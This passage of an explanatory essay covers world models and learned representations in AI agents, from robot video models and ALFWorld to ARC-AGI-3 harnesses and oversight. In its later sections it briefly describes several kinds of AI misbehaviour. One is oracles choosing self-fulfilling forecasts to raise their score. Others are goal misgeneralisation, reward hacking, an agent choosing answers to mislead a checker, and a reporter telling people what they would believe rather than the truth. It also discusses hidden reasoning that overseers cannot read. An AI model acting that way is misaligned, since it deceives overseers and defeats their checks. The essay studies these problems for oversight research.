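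DreamZero mostly avoids the causal problem rather than solving it. Its recordings show people using a robot for sensible purposes, so predicting the next frames amounts to predicting what a competent operator would do. This gives the robot a good action to copy without requiring the model to predict accurately what a bad action would cause. Ye and colleagues report that most failures began in the predicted video, and that the robot then carried out the mistaken plan accurately. To avoid this, the robot would need to compare the plan with alternatives, including actions that no operator would have taken.

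### Agents that begin with text

A language model learns its features from text that other people wrote, so it is another case of learning by watching. Text has an advantage over video because it often states actions and their consequences. Zhu points out that predicting the next word can therefore teach several things at once. For example, the model has to predict a result after "she let go of the glass", and it may have to predict what someone did about a problem after reading a description of it.

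Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to an environment that accepts written commands and training it by reinforcement learning. Several groups have also trained the model to predict how the environment will respond. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model when its description of the next state is close to the true one. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the model's prediction accuracy rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. Its success rate on the tasks rose from 13.0% to 32.6%, although this training gave no reward for completing them.

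In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent acted better because it could predict better. They rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model either for predicting the true next observation, for matching a real observation from a different moment, or at random, by coin flip. The agent then attempted ALFWorld tasks, with or without a list of the commands it could use.

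| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one try, with list | Solved within 64 tries, with list | Success in one try, no list | Solved within 64 tries, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% | 0.02% | 1% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% | 9% | 53% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% | 15% | 71% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% | 14% | 74% |

Training on mismatched observations made the agent's predictions much worse but kept most of the improvement. Without the list, training on mismatched observations did better than training on the true ones. Mismatched observations still show what ALFWorld's replies look like, but training on a coin flip, which carries no information about the household, also brought large gains.

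The model apparently had most of the features it needed for these tasks but used them badly. Without the list, 98% of its steps before training produced no command the environment could carry out. After training with coin-flip rewards, that fell to 56%, and the agent spent far less time repeating the same actions. Che and colleagues also found that trained agents weighed more alternatives before choosing.

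When the agent had a list, correct observations helped it choose well on the first try. The advantage over coin-flip rewards was about seven points. The advantage over mismatched observations was under three points and had disappeared by eight tries.

These results may overstate how well learning from text prepares a model to act, because ALFWorld consists of ordinary household actions that people often write about, and the model had already been trained to follow instructions. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of scientific tasks, neither the features learned from text nor better predictions of the next observation were enough. Training on true observations raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%, but the success rate in one try rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%.

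Predicting everything in the next observation may be the wrong target, since much of it is irrelevant to the agent's decision. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) instead builds the targets from the information the agent needs to make its decision. With the same imitation and reinforcement learning, this improved success over predicting the next observation by up to 6.3 points in one environment and 6.2 in another. In a separate test, it was the only form of world-model training that improved on imitation learning in all four environments. Che and colleagues' controls would be a good check on this result, because they could separate the benefit of the chosen content from the effects of extra training.

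*Model What Matters* (2026) selects which parts of the observations to predict during reinforcement learning, based on how the agent responds to each observation. It adds the error in predicting these parts to the reinforcement learning loss, like the auxiliary predictions used with camera images. It also adjusts the weight of each part according to how confidently the model already predicts it.

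### How much acting is enough?

The amount of recorded action used to train robots ranges from minutes to thousands of hours. DreamZero adapted to a new two-armed robot using 30 minutes of recordings and could then handle objects that weren't in them, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. But it had already learned from 500 hours on another robot with similar grippers, and the tasks were variations on picking things up and putting them down. V-JEPA 2's 62 hours are a better estimate of what a system needs if it starts with video alone and people supply intermediate goals.

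Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, used a hundred times more robot data than V-JEPA 2, but long tasks remained difficult. They kept a newer version of the V-JEPA encoder frozen and trained predictors on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from 12 kinds of robot. Given a single image of the final result, their largest model, with eight billion parameters, grasped an object in 67% of trials and lifted one in 50%, but completed only 27% of pick-and-place tasks. V-JEPA 2 scored higher on pick-and-place, but it was given intermediate goals, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

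In simulation, skills appeared in a consistent order as Zholus and colleagues increased the computation used in training. Moving the gripper to a target required about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and moving it while holding an object required about three times as many. Getting around an obstacle began to work at about 10²¹ operations. Pushing an object towards a target required about 10²², a hundred times as many as reaching. The gripper's motion depends almost entirely on the command, but a pushed object's motion also depends on its contact with the gripper.

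Better performance does not always require more recordings. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) fine-tuned its predictor on recordings from the same public collection that V-JEPA 2 had used and tested it on a robot arm. A planner using V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 20% of rotating tasks and no placing tasks. Slot-JEPA, which organises its predictions around objects, succeeded in 83.3% of rotating tasks and 76.7% of placing tasks. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its overall success rate from 35.2% to 58.3%, so part of its weakness lay in how it had learned the effects of actions, not in what it had learned from video.

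None of these robots had to learn by its own trial and error. For reaching, grasping and placing, recordings of people's actions can be enough. They may not be enough for a robot that copies decisions, because they may contain traces of what the demonstrator was already doing, such as the brake light. Tens of trials were enough to expose such traces in de Haan and colleagues' simplest tasks. A real car would fail to brake in some of those trials, so they would have to take place in a simulator or with a person ready to take over.

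## What the link means for building and overseeing AI agents

If agents depend on their representations, builders can expect better features to produce better agents, and overseers can hope to predict an agent's actions from its features. Whether the builders are right depends on what limits current agents. Overseers also need to know how an agent's features relate to its goals, and whether those features include the facts they would want to check.

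### What an agent carries from one move to the next

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the foundation ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Only the harness, the software that connects the model to the games, differed between the two.

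With the standard harness, Astra keeps only its own notes from one request to the next. The provider adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning, and it compacts long conversations instead of letting them overflow. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
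| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both harnesses supply everything needed to solve each game, so the gap suggests that the agent's summary of its history matters a great deal. More reasoning about each move did not make up for a poor summary, since Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

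The comparison doesn't prove the point, because the adapter changes two things at once. Retained reasoning also doesn't easily explain the bottom row, since a model set to do no reasoning should have little to retain. Compaction may account for most of the difference there. Alternatively, Astra may have trained with these features and handled the standard format badly because it was unfamiliar, whatever information the notes contained. A cleaner test would be to insert the compacted summary from a successful run into the standard harness, much as Wijmans and colleagues copied one blind agent's memory into another.

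An earlier experiment has the same weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI says its models train with retained reasoning, which supports the idea that part of the gain came from familiarity. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

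Astra's notes at least show what a useful summary looks like. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what it is carrying and the direction it faces. Others list the coordinates of each control and the order in which to use them. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote one program to model the moving patrols in a maze game and another to compare predictions with later observations. Kirsh would recognise these as symbolic representations, though nobody designed them for the game.

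The benchmark is no longer very informative about the best models. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to the adapter result and far from the standard one. Weaker models still score poorly. Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 89% on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles show the solver everything at once.

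Even a model with a perfect score hasn't been tested on the hardest part of the kitchen robot's problem, which is finding objects in a camera image, because it receives each frame as text. The games also have fixed rules and involve no chance.

### Failing to look, to match and to remember

Robots do face that problem. *RoboQuest* (2026) tests agents on physical tasks in which they must search for, inspect or test things. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed most episodes, yet they performed the underlying skills reliably when the researchers supplied the hidden information. This suggests that clumsy movement was not the main cause. But testing skills in isolation can't show what share of failures came from execution, so the researchers traced each failure back to missing evidence, a wrong decision, a disturbed scene or poor execution. If a robot never finds one object and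 drops another on the way to a tray, the first failure counts as missing evidence and the second as poor execution.

Failures caused by missing evidence are hard to classify as problems of either perception or planning. A robot may recognise everything it sees and still never open the right drawer. To search well, it also has to represent what it doesn't know, as Etzioni's softbot did when it marked facts about files as "unknown".

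Agents that operate websites also often fail between seeing and deciding. *EgoUseBench* (2026) classifies 604 failed runs from four models, including some in settings where the agent also receives first-person images from the user. In the ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures were linking failures, in which the agent didn't match the user's description to a suitable item on the site. When updates arrived during the task, linking accounted for half the failures of two models. For the other two, the most common problem was intent (45.7%), which means they settled on an item before it was clear which one the user meant, or pursued it after the request had changed. A language model did most of the classification and a human reviewed unclear cases, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

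Such percentages also depend on how researchers classify and count errors, so two benchmarks could report different shares of perception errors for identical behaviour. Suppose an agent reads a page correctly but clicks a few pixels to the left of the correct button. *CUADebug* (2026) calls this a grounding error and reserves "perception" for misunderstanding what is on the screen, whereas *OSReward* (2026) classes inaccurate coordinates as an action error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts the click in the same tier as losing track of earlier context, and records only the earliest decisive failure, while *OSReward* allows several labels per run.

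Memory is the category that matters most for representation. An agent that forgets a price it read ten pages ago perceived the price correctly and may still plan sensibly from what it remembers, but its summary of the history has lost a feature it needs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that agents on long tasks mostly had the basic ability to click and write code. They failed because they lost track of information and of the task's actual state, acted on screens that had already changed, and skipped checks. The information they needed was usually available somewhere, but they often kept the state of the task only in compressed reasoning. They also struggled with specialised work such as exact geometry, which better memory alone wouldn't fix.

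On this evidence, representation limits current agents more in keeping an accurate record of what they have seen and what they have yet to find out than in recognising what is in front of them.

### Prediction without goals

Better features would make agents more capable, but a system can have them without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this distinction to propose a safer system, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations instead of acting on the world. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. Richens and colleagues cite the paper among proposals for passive oracles, which they describe as essentially world models.

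Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system to guard ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and the agent could go ahead only if

P(harm | h, do(a)) < ε

The threshold ε has to be very low. A robot that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a risk just under 0.1%, would still cause almost ten harmful events a day on average.

The main objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent: propose several actions, use the predictor to estimate where each would lead, carry out the best one, and repeat. LeWorldModel, which trains without reward, already acts this way when paired with its planner. Language models learn to predict text, yet Che and colleagues found that even rewards assigned by coin flip made one much better at household tasks.

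This objection is correct that little has to be added to a predictor to make it an agent, but people would still have to add it. A system that only answers questions doesn't pursue anything between questions, and its owners can refuse to connect it to a planner or to answer requests for plans. The proposal therefore depends on controlling access, which will be harder if agents are more profitable than advisers. An agent built this way can also be slow, since V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds of search per action, though faster hardware would shorten that time.

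Predictions can also change what they predict. If a robot forecasts that a café will run out of cups, customers may rush to get one and make the forecast true. A system trained for accuracy could therefore improve its score by choosing self-fulfilling forecasts. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed hiding the system's answers on randomly chosen occasions and training it only on those. The system then cannot improve its training score by influencing readers, but the method works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check without having read the forecast.

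### Goals made of learned features

A system's representation limits what goals it can pursue. The corridor robot, for example, could not learn to head for the red wall while its encoder left out the wall's colour.

Having the right feature doesn't guarantee the right goal either. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but they tended to run to the end and ignore the coin. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every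 key helped the agents earn more reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, they kept collecting keys they didn't need.

The reward in these games was correct, but in training "reach the coin" and "reach the end" always earned the same amount, so it did not distinguish between them. Moving the coin in 1% of training levels would separate the two goals, but a policy that always ran to the end could still succeed in at least 99% of levels. The driver's brake light creates the same ambiguity for a network that copies actions. Unlike that network, an agent that learns from reward acts for itself throughout training, but it can still settle on the wrong feature because it never meets a case where the two features disagree.

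In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such goals inside the network of an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and by editing these they could partly redirect the agent to places they chose. A probe that detected the cheese's position would have been misleading evidence that the agent's only goal was to reach the cheese, because the corner also influenced where it went.

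The kitchen robot could fail in the same way if its table always stood by the window during training. Its designers would first have to realize that the table's position might matter, and then include some training episodes with the table elsewhere.

### Goals that refer to a person's model

Suppose the designers anticipate every such confusion and ask the robot to keep the milk fresh. Freshness is a variable in a person's model of the world, but the robot's model might lack it and track bacteria, acidity and temperature instead. Wentworth called the general difficulty the pointers problem in a 2020 essay of that name. People's values concern things in their own world models, not raw sense data, so an agent serving those values has to find what corresponds to those things in its own model or in the world.

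If z is the robot's latent state and x is the person's variable, the robot needs a translation t with

x = t(z)

The translation can fail because z lacks the information, as when the robot has no sensor for smell. It can also fail because x has no clear meaning in the new case. If a new process keeps milk harmless for a year but changes its taste, a more accurate model of milk won't help the robot decide whether to call it fresh. The person may not have decided whether such milk counts as fresh, and might change their mind after learning how the process works.

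Success at many tasks only partly helps to match an agent's concepts to its user's. Earlier comparisons of vision and language networks found that the networks agree on broad categories but much less on fine detail. A robot and its owner may therefore agree on what counts as milk but disagree on whether borderline milk is "fresh". The linking failures in *EgoUseBench* are a small, practical version of this problem, since the agent has the user's description and the website but doesn't connect them.

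Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so an agent that ignores those concepts will misread their values. The paper analyses this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent uses a person's actions to infer what they want.

Suppose a robot watches a visitor choose tea over coffee. The coffee is nearer, but only through a gate that looks like a solid panel, so the tea seems nearer to anyone who doesn't notice the gate. Half of visitors prefer tea. Visitors always take their preferred drink when it seems nearer. When it seems farther, they make the longer trip for it only one time in five and otherwise take the nearer drink. A robot that assumes the visitor knows about the gate will be certain that the visitor prefers tea, because a coffee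 lover who knew about it would have taken the coffee. But if half of visitors notice the gate, whichever drink they prefer, then tea lovers choose tea 60% of the time and coffee lovers choose it 40% of the time, so the robot should be only 60% confident that the visitor prefers tea.

Rane and colleagues propose inferring the person's concepts and values together. In their experiments, people reasoned about the concepts behind someone else's actions in a similar way. This supports a weaker claim than the title might suggest. Values depend on concepts, but an agent can learn both together, as DQN did with its features and policy. A follow-up, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024), makes a stronger claim, that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Requiring complete agreement on concepts would be too demanding, because people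 cooperate without it.

### Checking plans against the agent's own model

Overseers would not have to trust an agent's goals as much if they could check its plans. To do that, they need a model of what the plans will cause, which may be impossible to build by hand in a domain the agent understands better than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest using their theorem to extract the model from the agent's choices, which works even if the network's weights are private. The method is most accurate for agents that are good at long tasks. The researchers also expect these agents to be the ones for which problems such as reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend, matter most.

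Unlike probing, the proposal lets the person asking the questions choose the states, so the answers come in terms that person already understands. But the number of questions grows very quickly as facts are added. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen define about a billion states, and with ten possible actions there are more than ten billion combinations to ask about. Richens and colleagues tested the method on 20 states and call for scalable versions.

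Safety checks often concern rare events, for which the theorem's bound is loose. If a cup's handle comes off once in a thousand lifts, an agent with a failure rate of 0.05 needs goals about 210,000 steps deep before the bound guarantees an estimate of that probability to within 10%. The estimate may be more accurate than the bound in practice, but the checker would have no guarantee of that.

A deeper difficulty is that extraction assumes the agent pursues the goals it is given. Richens and colleagues note that planning, inverse reinforcement learning and their own method each start with two of the environment, the goal and the policy, and work out the third. Theirs works out the environment from the policy and the goal, but the goal is often what an overseer doubts. If a robot told to reach the table really heads for the window, the probabilities extracted from its choices between goals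 about the table will be misleading. An agent could also choose its answers to mislead the checker. The procedure can also miss knowledge that the agent has but uses badly.

Reading the latent state directly avoids some of these problems, but training may have removed the variable the checker needs. Wang and colleagues warn that a compact latent model can support efficient control while hiding the physical structure needed for inspection or safety-critical use. For example, the temperature of the coffee may never affect the best route for a robot that carries cups, so an encoder trained on reward can drop it. But a person checking whether the robot should pass a cup over a child's head would need to know the temperature.

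Even when the information survives, people may not be able to read it, which is a practical form of the pointers problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers training a second network, called a reporter, to answer people's questions from the latent state of a network that predicts camera footage. The obvious training data are questions that people can answer themselves. But on those questions, a reporter that answers according to the latent state gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage, so the training data can't distinguish them. Only the first is useful when someone has tampered with the camera. If training produces the second, the reporter itself shows goal misgeneralisation, the problem it was meant to detect.

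The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses illustrate how requiring readable memory might reduce an agent's performance. With the standard harness, Astra could carry its earlier reasoning forward only through notes that people can see, although some were in a dense shorthand. With the adapter, Astra scored far higher, but it could carry forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. If the gap is mostly due to unfamiliar formatting, training models to keep good visible notes might close much of it. If hidden states hold more of what the agent needs than notes do, developers will have a reason to choose the version that is harder to oversee.

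Designers can reduce this loss of information by deciding before training which variables a checker will need and adding a training objective that requires the encoder to keep them. In Pendharkar's small images, reward labels on 2% of the steps were just enough to preserve a feature that latent prediction had discarded, and temperature labels could preserve temperature in the same way. This uses some capacity and protects only the variables the designers chose. If they leave out temperature and the encoder drops it, no probe of the latent state can recover it. The checker then needs a separate sensor and a separate model of how the robot's actions will affect the coffee.
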